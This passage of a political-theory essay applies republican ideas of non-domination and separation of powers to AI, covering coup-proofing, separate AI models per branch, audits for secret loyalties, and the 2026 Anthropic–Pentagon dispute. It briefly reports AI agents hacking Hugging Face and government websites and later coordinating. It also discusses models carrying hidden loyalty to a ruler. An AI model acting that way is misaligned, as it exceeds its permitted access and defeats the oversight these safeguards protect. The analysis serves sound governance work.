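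The two views agree more when power lasts. If the chance of interference is 1% each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one interference in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Carter and Kramer would therefore also have reason to limit a ruler whom nobody could remove. Nobody knows how to estimate this yearly chance for a superintelligent AI system, which makes it risky to rely on good character alone. But their view makes it easier to see when a safeguard is excessive. Watching everyone's computer to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk would probably interfere with people more than it protected them.

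### Mutual restraint between states

States can also dominate one another, and a world government strong enough to prevent this could itself dominate every state. The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another. It differs from anarchy, where no one has authority, and from hierarchy, where one member rules the rest. In *Bounding Power* (2010 edition), he argues that security requires avoiding both, and that technology has expanded the area over which this is necessary. He concludes that the world now needs a government built on mutual restraint.

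Deudney's historical case in *The Philadelphian system* (1995) is the American union between 1787 and 1861. He argues that it was not a full state, because the federal government had no monopoly on legitimate force, but that its member states weren't independent enough to count as separate countries. He cites John Locke's remark that being exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse than being exposed to that of 100,000 single men. Someone who directed millions of obedient AI systems would be a more extreme version of Locke's commander.

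The Civil War ended this order after 74 years, when mutual restraints failed to contain the conflict over slavery. Even while those restraints worked, they left enslaved people subject to their masters, the relationship republicans use to explain domination. Similarly, a treaty that stopped governments from using AI to dominate one another would not stop them from dominating their own citizens.

It is also unclear what held the union together. Deudney emphasises its structure, but he notes that the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau emphasised national identity. If Morgenthau was right, mutual restraint would be harder to achieve between the United States and China, which share much less than the American states did. A single case can't settle which explanation is right. The union survived decades of argument about slavery, so it didn't need agreement on everything, but that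 disagreement eventually broke it apart. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, adds that Deudney doesn't explain how the world could form such a union without the violence and rigid hierarchy it is supposed to prevent.

### How much shared belief the theory needs

Some republicans have wanted citizens to share a great deal. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that laws should express a general will directed at the common good, and that citizens who refuse to obey it should be "forced to be free". He also proposed a civil religion with a few simple dogmas, including a benevolent God, an afterlife and the sanctity of the laws. He would have let the state banish anyone who did not believe them, because he thought such people could not be good citizens.

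Civic humanists such as Hannah Arendt see active citizenship as part of the best human life. They can tolerate people who live differently, but they still rank a politician's way of life above a hermit's.

Most contemporary republicans, including Pettit, require less agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat civic virtue as a means of protecting freedom and reject the idea that laws must express a single collective will. Someone can challenge a law in court without sharing the outlook of the government or of the law's other challengers. Lovett and Pettit compare citizens to rivals in a tennis match, who both want to win but accept the same rules. Citizens can accept democratic rules reluctantly and for different reasons, as in what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen 2023) notes that Pettit uses non-domination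 to argue for a state that is neutral between ideas of a good life.

Pettit's version still needs enough citizens to notice when the government abuses its power and be willing to support the people who protest, including people they dislike. Lovett and Pettit accept that this vigilance may be missing where a government intimidates its citizens or where citizens don't care about politics. A monastery can safely ignore politics only if enough people outside it pay attention.

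A government might therefore want schools to teach vigilance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans who support this may have to give up strict neutrality, though they can still tolerate a wide range of views. Lessons in questioning authority could conflict with the teachings of a religious community that values obedience. Such lessons would limit pluralism, but much less than Rousseau's proposal would. They would amount to a belief rule only if people lost rights or offices for disagreeing with them.

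How much non-domination limits pluralism also depends on how much weight it has against other goods. If a country regulated every detail of its citizens' lives through rules that no official could bend, nobody would have a master, but people would have almost no room to live differently. According to *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, liberals have wanted a pluralistic civil society even where freedom of expression and association threatens republican freedom. If non-domination always came first, officials might feel entitled to reorganise any church whose leaders had power over its members.

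### Domination by AI systems

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the algorithms behind social media and online advertising already dominate people, because companies can use them to influence what people think and do without having to answer for it. Some of his examples are weak, such as the man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts won't spoil the surprise. This is a nuisance, but nobody is trying to control him. In a stronger case, OpenAI cut off Victor Miller, who had used ChatGPT to build a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton grants that this may seem reasonable, but a company made a decision about an election without having to answer to the voters.

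People can stop using a platform, but Hamilton points out that they will still live under politicians elected by those who stay. He wants users to have what Pettit calls "antipower", meaning power of their own over those who could interfere with them. For example, platforms could explain their recommendations and make them easier to override. He also calls for international institutions that can hold companies to account across borders, though these would need checks of their own. None of this requires users or companies to hold particular beliefs.

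Hamilton also reports a contrary view from Sparks and Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone. An algorithm that decides on loans has no bad moods and could be less arbitrary than a bank manager. They still think citizens must be able to challenge its decisions, because it might be carrying out its creators' wishes. The claim that algorithms have no will is harder to defend for newer AI agents. Lovett and Pettit think that a corporation has a will because it makes decisions based on lasting purposes and a picture of its situation, and an AI agent that pursues a goal for days arguably does something similar.

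People could lose all control over an AI system if it became so capable that they could no longer judge it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, contrasts such a system with a central bank. Legislators may know less about money than the bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. People might be unable to tell whether a vastly superior AI system's policies had worked or its explanations made sense. All the checks would then fail together, because each requires people to assess the system's performance. A legal right to shut the system down would be of little use to people who couldn't tell when to use it, even if the system's goals were good.

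One objection is that theories designed for human rulers were bound to give this result. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. The argument assumes that the AI system's reasoning would be beyond human understanding. If the reasoning were merely hidden, better tools for inspecting AI might solve much of the problem.

When people can't follow an expert's reasoning, they already control the expert by asking other experts, and they might use rival AI systems in the same way. Rost allows that several systems checking one another might help, but they would have to be unable or unwilling to combine, like the three masters. If no such check worked, people's only protection would be the values of the system that governed them, and everyone would have to live with whatever values its makers had given it.

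## Separation of powers, and why it depends on disagreement

Constitution writers have long tried not to rely on anyone's good values. They divide power among office-holders who have reasons to oppose one another, so that a bad ruler meets resistance even from people who are no better. This works only if the office-holders disagree, at least about which of them should have power.

### Two cures for faction

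In *The Federalist 10*, published in November 1787, James Madison considered making everyone agree and rejected the idea. Madison had helped draft the US Constitution and wrote the essay to help persuade New York to ratify it. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, large or small, whose common passion or interest works against other people's rights or the lasting interests of the community. He argued that a government can either remove the causes of faction or control its effects. Removing the causes would mean abolishing liberty or giving every citizen "the same opinions, the same passions, and the same interests".

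Madison thought that abolishing liberty would be worse than faction. He compared liberty to air, which fire needs but which nobody would get rid of to prevent fires. He thought it was impossible to make everyone agree, because people reason imperfectly and self-love biases their opinions. They also differ in ability, so they acquire different amounts and kinds of property and want different laws, as creditors and debtors do. He added that people with nothing serious to disagree about fight over trivial things.

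Madison's objection that uniform opinion is impossible is weaker for AI. No government can reliably give millions of people the same opinions, but a developer can copy one model millions of times. If those copies did the work of officials, a government could have uniform opinion at least among its own staff.

Madison concluded that governments can control the effects of faction but not its causes. Voters can defeat a minority faction. A majority faction is more dangerous because it can oppress everyone else by winning votes, and he doubted that morality or religion would hold it back. He relied instead on the size of the country. A large country contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share an oppressive aim. If one does, its members will struggle to find out how many they are and to act together. A religious sect might dominate one state, but sects elsewhere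 would keep it from dominating the country.

Like Madison's argument, Lovett and Pettit's answer to Simpson depends on it being hard for people to combine, so if AI makes combining easier, it will weaken both.

### Means and motives

Citizens also need protection from the government. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French philosopher Montesquieu distinguished between making laws, carrying them out and judging cases. Someone who both makes and carries out the laws can write tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically. If the judge also makes the laws, nobody can predict what the law will be, and if the judge also commands the police, he can oppress whomever he convicts.

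Dividing power among different kinds of people is a much older idea. *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022) credits Aristotle with suggesting that the best government might mix rule by one person, a few and the many. In such a government, the rich and the poor each have a share of power and an obvious reason to defend it. The American constitution did not assign its branches to hereditary classes, so its supporters had to explain why a president, a legislator and a judge would oppose one another.

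Madison argued in *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, that each branch needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. He also argued that they should not depend on another branch for their pay. He made an exception for how judges are chosen, partly because they need special skills and partly because people appointed for life soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them.

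Independent officials still need the power to resist one another and a motive to use it. Their powers include the president's veto and Congress's control of spending, and their motive is personal ambition. Someone who enjoys the powers of an office will defend them against other officials, which also protects the public. If a president wanted to jail newspaper editors, legislators could refuse to pass the necessary law or fund the prosecutions, and judges could refuse to convict. They might do so because they love a free press, but it would be enough if they resented the president for trying to do their jobs.

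Madison expected the legislature to dominate the other branches, so he wanted to split it into two houses with little connection to each other, and to strengthen the executive. The states would provide a second layer of protection, since they and the federal government would control each other.

Madison also considered giving power to someone independent of the majority, such as a hereditary king, who could protect minorities from it. He thought this was risky because the king might side with the majority or turn against everyone. The same objection applies to putting a superintelligent AI system in charge as a neutral guardian. Madison preferred a society with so many kinds of citizens that an unjust majority would rarely form. He thought a variety of interests protects civil rights in the same way that a variety of sects protects religious freedom. So pluralism is part of what protects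 people from concentrated power. But it protects only those who can take part, and enslaved Americans could not.

### When one party holds every branch

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged Madison's account of motives in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* reports that the article caused controversy months before it came out, because it attacked an idea that American schoolchildren can recite.

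Levinson and Pildes argue that officials are usually more loyal to their party than to their branch. A senator's career depends on voters and donors who want certain policies, few of whom care about the Senate's powers. If the president belongs to her party, his success helps her, and an investigation of him could make her lose the next election. So the branches check one another mainly when different parties control them.

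The best-known clashes between Congress and presidents fit this pattern. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists the Watergate investigation, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings. In each case Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. Democrats also controlled the House both times it impeached Donald Trump, in 2019 and 2021.

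But a list of famous clashes leaves out the times when an opposing Congress did nothing. Elinson, a legal scholar, argues that even under divided government, Congress has not defended its powers for long, because the parties are themselves divided. He draws on the impeachments of Clinton and Trump and on efforts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security. In 2019, for instance, disagreements among Democrats delayed the impeachment inquiry for months and narrowed the charges. To check a president, a legislature therefore needs members who oppose the president and can agree on what to do.

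Officials sometimes defend their institution against their own side. In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy, James Comey, resisted White House pressure to approve a surveillance programme they believed was unlawful, although the president who wanted it had appointed them. Ambition doesn't explain this well, since they risked their jobs. Lawyers who work in a department for years may come to care about its reputation and standards, and this can lead them to refuse. Neither Madison's theory nor party loyalty fully accounts for that motive.

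If Levinson and Pildes are even partly right, uniform belief weakens the separation of powers. Suppose a country, fearing an AI-enabled coup, allows only people with approved democratic beliefs to hold office. The rule might keep out some plotters, but it would also put one camp in charge of every branch. If a leader from that camp then broke the law to defend its ideals, the officials best placed to stop her would also be the most likely to excuse her. Whoever decided which beliefs counted as democratic would also have power over every branch.

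Officials who share an ideology can still be rivals, as the history of one-party states shows. But an official who merely wants a colleague's job has little reason to defend people outside the party. Officials also need to agree on who holds which power, even if they agree on little else. A president's veto, for example, has no effect unless the legislature, the police and the army all accept that the president is entitled to use it.

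### Setting armed forces against one another

A veto is also useless against an army that ignores it. Many rulers therefore divide their armed forces, so that no commander can seize power without a fight. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. Officers attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970 and was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote.

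The main technique is to build a second army. It must be able to fight any disloyal troops near the palace and other coup targets, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. Quinlivan thinks it needs weapons similar to the regular army's and a commander outside the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and put much of its National Guard between those troops and the capital. In 1998 Iraq had 18 regular divisions and six Republican Guard divisions. All three countries also had several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

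These rulers divided their armed forces and also practised severe exclusion, giving the most sensitive posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of their own sect. In Syria, Kurds, Sunnis, Druzes and Isma'ilis successively lost their positions in the officer corps, until Alawites, the religious minority to which Asad belonged, held nearly all the important ones. Dividing an army is a capacity rule and doesn't logically require favouring a sect. But a ruler who wants the second army to protect him personally will look for people whose fate is tied to his.

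Quinlivan calculates the limit to how far Asad could take this. Alawites made up 12% of Syria's population, and about 11.4% of Syrians were men aged 20 to 39. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been only 13.7 of them for every thousand Syrians. A government that has to keep order by force may need as many as 20. Asad needed help from other groups because he could not have held down a country in revolt with young Alawite men alone. A ruler with robot soldiers would not need that help and might have to trust only a few engineers.

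### Whether divided forces prevent coups

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has tested whether dividing the army helps rulers stay in power. Her *6+1 Questions* (2021) explains that many earlier studies looked at rulers who set up rival forces and survived, whereas she also examined those who fell. The survivors might have survived anyway. De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and other sources to find out who commanded, staffed and equipped each force. She reports that the resulting dataset covers 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010.

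*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combined statistics with 16 case studies and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival security forces. Officers in separate forces rarely meet, so they may find it hard to plan a coup together. Or the rival force may fight back, because the new rulers would probably demote or disband it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that 12 of the 16 attempts failed, and that resistance explained the outcomes much better than difficulty in planning did.

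However, rulers with rival forces did not face fewer coup attempts. Attempts were more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force, perhaps because regular officers resented it. De Bruin can't rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more attempts the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no significant effect.

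Rival forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to war. Even when no coup occurs, these arrangements weaken a country's army, as Quinlivan points out.

Other researchers see less benefit. Gutmann, who also studies coups, doubts that rival forces prevent them and wants to know whether De Bruin's results on coup success hold up with other measures. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that these methods give rulers more time in power but don't make officers much less inclined to attempt coups.

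De Bruin's evidence comes mostly from countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, and the rulers who benefited were often dictators. The evidence suggests that dividing the armed forces makes power harder to seize, but doesn't make anyone want it less. If rival forces resist a coup because their members fear for their own future, as she argues, robot soldiers with no careers to lose might not resist. Splitting a robot army between two commanders would help only if the commanders were people with something to lose, or if the robots' training made them resist, and it would risk civil war either way.

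### An executive without reluctant officials

Civil servants, like soldiers, can check a president by refusing to cooperate. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained presidents even as their power grew, and that AI removes those constraints. His title alludes to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US president has authority over the whole executive branch. In practice, a president can't read every file or supervise roughly two million civilian employees, many of whom can stall, resign or talk to Congress. AI agents could apply the president's instructions in every office at once and report any employee who didn't follow them.

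Much of this might be welcome. Voters who elect a president to change a policy have reason to be annoyed if unelected officials quietly prevent it. The loss comes in cases like Ashcroft and Comey's, where the order may be illegal. If AI systems had held the two men's jobs and treated the president's own view of the law as final, the surveillance programme would have met no resistance within the Justice Department.

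Madison worried that the legislature would dominate the other branches, but AI could make the executive dominant instead, because the executive has most of the staff, data and weapons that AI could make more effective. His remedy was to divide the strongest branch and strengthen the weaker ones. Applying this to AI would mean that no single system ran both the police and the tax office, and that legislators and judges had AI good enough to examine what the executive was doing.

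### Three branches, one model

The simplest way to strengthen the legislature and the courts is to give each branch of government its own AI system. Madison's rules about appointments and pay apply to these systems quite directly. The executive should not choose the courts' model, pay for it or run it on its own computers. Otherwise the executive could threaten to cancel the contract in the middle of a case, or install an update that made the model's output more favorable to the government.

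Separate systems are valuable because they are less likely to fail together. Suppose a president may use military AI inside the country only if all three branches approve, and each branch relies on an AI model to assess whether the request is lawful. Suppose also that each model has a 5% chance of being compromised, for example because someone has given it a secret loyalty to the president. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance.

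Suppose an AI model has a 5% chance of approving an illegal request. If all three branches of government use the same model, they provide only one check between them, and the request has a 5% chance of getting through. If they use three models that fail independently, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Sharing a model therefore makes the request 400 times as likely to get through.

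Real models would fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each still has a 5% chance of being compromised, but one percentage point of that comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a saboteur at a company that supplies training data to every developer. The chance that all three fail is then just over 1%, about 80 times what it would be if the models were independent. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth or fifth branch would hardly help, because the saboteur would compromise those models too.

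Buying from different vendors is therefore only a first step. Two vendors may have built on the same open-weight model, trained on each other's outputs or rented the same data centre. Their models may also make the same mistakes without colluding, because models from different developers often give similar answers. Systems that are independent when a court buys them might also start to coordinate later, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did.

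Separate models also have to be trained or instructed to object, because a model has no office or reputation to defend. A legislature could have its model trained to look for threats to the legislature's powers, much as a lawyer looks after a client. If each branch did this, the models would check one another. But if the majority party controlled the training, the legislature's model might learn to serve the party instead. It would then be unlikely to object to overreach by a president of the same party, which is the problem Levinson and Pildes describe.

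A rule that no two branches may rely on the same developer regulates capacity, but it would regulate belief if the law also required each branch's model to have a particular political outlook. A practical drawback of the capacity rule is that few developers have models near the frontier. A court that had to settle for an open-weight model might be using one several months behind the model used by the executive it was supposed to examine.

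### Several approvals for consequential actions

Requiring several approvals helps prevent wrongful actions, but it also makes legitimate ones harder to take. If every branch must approve, a single compromised model can block an action that is legal and urgent. The table uses the same three independent models and assumes that an uncompromised model always judges correctly.

| Approvals needed | Chance that compromised models can force through an illegal action | Chance that they can block a legal one |
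|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

With a single shared model, every figure in the table would be 5%. When all three must approve, a shared model would therefore wrongly block actions less often than three separate ones, though this is a poor reason to want one. The right number of approvals depends on which mistake is worse. Sending armed robots against a crowd is hard to undo and can usually wait, so requiring all three approvals makes sense. A country under missile attack can't wait, so it might accept any two approvals, or even one.

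The approvals also have to be physically necessary, because a law that requires a judge's consent does not stop robotic weapons that can work without it. Engineers could design the weapons to stay locked until each branch supplies its own digital key, as some bank vaults need two keyholders. Someone outside the executive would have to inspect the weapons to make sure the executive could not copy the keys or replace the locks.

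A system that requires several approvals for AI agents' actions may be easier to defeat with speed than with force. If agents ask for approval thousands of times a day, judges and legislators will either approve the requests without reviewing them or ask their own AI to decide. Approving without review removes the check, while delegating to AI makes it depend on how independent the models are. It seems better to require several approvals only for a short list of actions, such as using force at home, retraining military models and changing who can give them orders.

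### Training, auditing and deployment in different hands

Power over an AI system can also be divided before any branch of government uses it. Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, asks what happens when a single algorithm sets the rules for its own operation, carries them out and judges whether its results are acceptable. Montesquieu's worry about combining these powers applies to such software, and equally to a company that trains a model, certifies that it is safe and then runs it for the government.

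One organisation could train the model, another could audit it and a third could run it. A developer that inserted a secret loyalty would have to get it past an auditor that gained nothing from hiding it. The auditor could not insert one itself, because it would have no power to change the model. The operator could check that the digital fingerprint of the model it was running matched that of the model the auditor had approved, so the developer could not secretly substitute a different model. The operator might also change the model, so the auditor would need to keep checking it after deployment.

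This protects people only while the three stay separate. If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Madison wanted no branch to depend on another for its pay for the same reason. Auditors also need data and capable AI, which Forethought fears they will lack. The state could pay for the audits, but it shouldn't be the only auditor, because it is also a customer and the model might be secretly loyal to it.

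Several auditors with different outlooks would be better than one. A security firm might search for hidden instructions, a civil liberties group might test whether the model reports peaceful protesters to the police, and experts from a religious minority might notice hostility that the other two missed. If the government licensed only auditors who shared its politics, they would be more likely to overlook the same things, and they might all mistake a model's bias towards the government for good sense.

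## Keeping governments and AI companies able to check each other

Governments already control the police, the courts and the army, and licensing auditors would give them more power. But companies train the most capable AI systems and employ most of the people who understand them. As long as governments control the use of force and companies control AI, each needs the other and can resist it.

A government can prosecute an AI company's chief executive, cancel the company's contracts or cut off its supply of chips. The company can refuse to build something, sue the government or tell the public what officials asked for, and its engineers can resign. A president who wants to use AI to track political opponents therefore needs help from people outside the government, while a chief executive who wants a private robot army has to hide it from a government with its own military.

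### Capture, seizure and alliance

A company could gain control of a state without a coup if officials came to depend on it. Suppose the tax office, the courts and the army all ran on one company's models. A regulator who caught the company breaking the law could not shut it down without also shutting down much of the government. Stead and Hobbs count corporate capture of governing bodies among the ways AI could leave most people without political power.

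The state could also seize the company, either through emergency laws or by sending troops. If the engineers had quit in response, the state would once have gained little, because nobody else could have improved the models. The more research AI does, the less their departure matters. Automation also weakens resistance at the top. Stead and Hobbs point out that company leaders, like heads of state, have had to rely on a coalition, in their case directors and senior executives, and that loyal AI could replace it.

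If a government and an AI company form an alliance, the company supplies the AI and the government protects the company from the law. This may be the hardest failure to notice, because neither side has a reason to complain. A single deal can end any balance between two parties. Legislators, judges, journalists and rival companies then have to resist the government and the company at once.

### Estimates of the risk

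In its November 2026 estimates, nonplus's *Paths to extreme power concentration* puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, given superintelligence this century and AI that does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. The routes through a company leader add up to about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

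Nobody has ever taken over the world with AI, so the probability of each route is a judgement, and modest changes in these judgements can change the results a lot. If the company routes were twice as likely and didn't overlap with the others, the total would rise to 31% and companies would account for just over half of it. The total also depends on both assumptions holding. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of that would put the chance of this outcome at about 9%, leaving aside futures in which either assumption fails.

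The ranking is easier to defend than the figures. A head of government already has an army, a police force and the legal right to command them, and needs only the AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, even an elected leader could subdue the opposition by using AI to improve surveillance and law enforcement. A chief executive would first have to acquire armed force without the state noticing. If the ranking is right, safeguards that restrain companies by strengthening the head of government could increase the overall risk.

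### What Anthropic refused

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, disagreed over who should set limits on military AI. The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of altering or shutting down a deployed model.

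In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

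Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

Congress created the designation in 2010 to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The department's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, wrote a four-page memo to justify applying the designation to Anthropic, which he called hostile. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

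### Two courts disagree

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused the 2010 law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

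The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion under a 2018 procurement law. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority found that Hegseth had acted within that law and the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At a hearing in May, one of the two majority judges had worried that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), a concern that would apply to every supplier's models.

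Lin's ruling therefore protects Anthropic from the measures she struck down, but the department can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. MeriTalk reported that the department was already about two-thirds of the way through replacing Claude by June.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that voters elect a president, not technology executives, to direct the army. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues more narrowly that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of essential AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to request exceptions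 to its limits. If an army had only one supplier and needed its permission during an attack, elected officials would be acting at the company's discretion, which Pettit would call domination.

Anthropic's defenders answer that refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. The government could buy from someone else, and Hegseth himself said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Punishing a supplier also discourages others from refusing. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors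 uncertain. Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google all filed briefs supporting the company.

These positions are closer than they look, because Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business and Lin accepts that the government may take its business elsewhere. They still disagree about what else the government may do to a company that refuses. It is hard to see why protecting the army from a veto required stopping a military contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

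Having several suppliers protects a government from any one company's veto, but it also makes companies a weaker check on the government. Suppose each of five companies has an 80% chance of refusing an abusive request, independently of the others. A government that can ask only one company gets what it wants 20% of the time, but if it can ask all five, it finds a willing supplier about 67% of the time, since the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%. One company's limits therefore can't replace a law, and if the public wants to rule out AI-powered mass surveillance, Congress has to forbid it whichever company supplies the AI.

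### Views or conduct

The demand for "all lawful uses" was a rule about conduct. Hegseth had ordered officials to put the same term into every AI contract, and a supplier could accept it while holding any political opinion. In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals judges also focused on conduct, describing Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision. A company that had quietly refused the same terms would probably have lost its contract too.

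It is less clear that such a company would have faced a ban across the whole government and a boycott by military contractors. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Trump attacked the company's politics, and Hegseth promised to replace it with a "more patriotic service". No other supplier refused the same terms without criticising the government, so there is no direct comparison. Still, the officials' words suggest that the government ended the contract because of what Anthropic did, and imposed the wider penalties at least partly because of what the company believed and said. To that extent, the penalties worked as a rule about beliefs, even though the government presented them as a security measure.

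### The White House commitment

On 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei was at the White House with other AI executives. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points. The companies are to adopt controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, give their own staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, commission outside audits, and have an independent board committee review the results.

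Each company hires its own auditor, and auditors who depend on a company for their pay have a reason to be lenient with it. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that a committee drawn from the company's own board would receive the auditor's reports. No public authority receives the reports.

The commitment includes no formal sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned consequences for companies that break it but didn't specify them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to some dates in early December. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal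 standards and aim to hold its first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The government may still be able to punish a company informally. The companies agreed to these dates with a White House task force whose vice chairs include Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). After what happened to Anthropic, a company might treat such a request as an order. This could make the commitment more effective, but a company can't appeal against an unwritten threat, and officials could use the same threat to demand political loyalty.

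In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg called it a start. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, it took effect while Congress was deadlocked, and the White House has considered making it legally binding.

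Critics doubt that companies will report on themselves honestly. Görgen points out that OpenAI failed to notice that its agents had accessed the websites of two US government agencies. Researchers at an independent laboratory discovered the access. OpenAI also left an intrusion into Australia's public health system off a list of incidents it published. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre at Harvard, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk.

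The commitment could also bring the government and the companies too close. Trump described it as a form of protection, and Nvidia's chief executive said the developers were "moving together as one". If that happened, people outside the agreement would have to check the government and the companies together.

### Laws, whistleblowers and public ownership

The main alternatives differ in what they regulate and whose power they increase.

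| Safeguard | Kind of rule | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitment | Conduct, but voluntary | Company boards, and officials who can apply informal pressure |
| Statutory oversight | Mostly conduct, with some limits on capacity | Regulators and whoever can dismiss them |
| Whistleblower protection | Conduct | Employees |
| Public ownership | Capacity | Whoever controls the government's stake |

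Statutory oversight would give AI companies legal duties in place of voluntary promises. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes several proposals before Congress. One would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI. Another would require the biggest companies to ensure they can always shut down their most capable systems. A third would have government-assigned testers examine models before release or broad internal use, and would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries. Testing before internal use matters because a company could gain a decisive advantage from a model it never releases.

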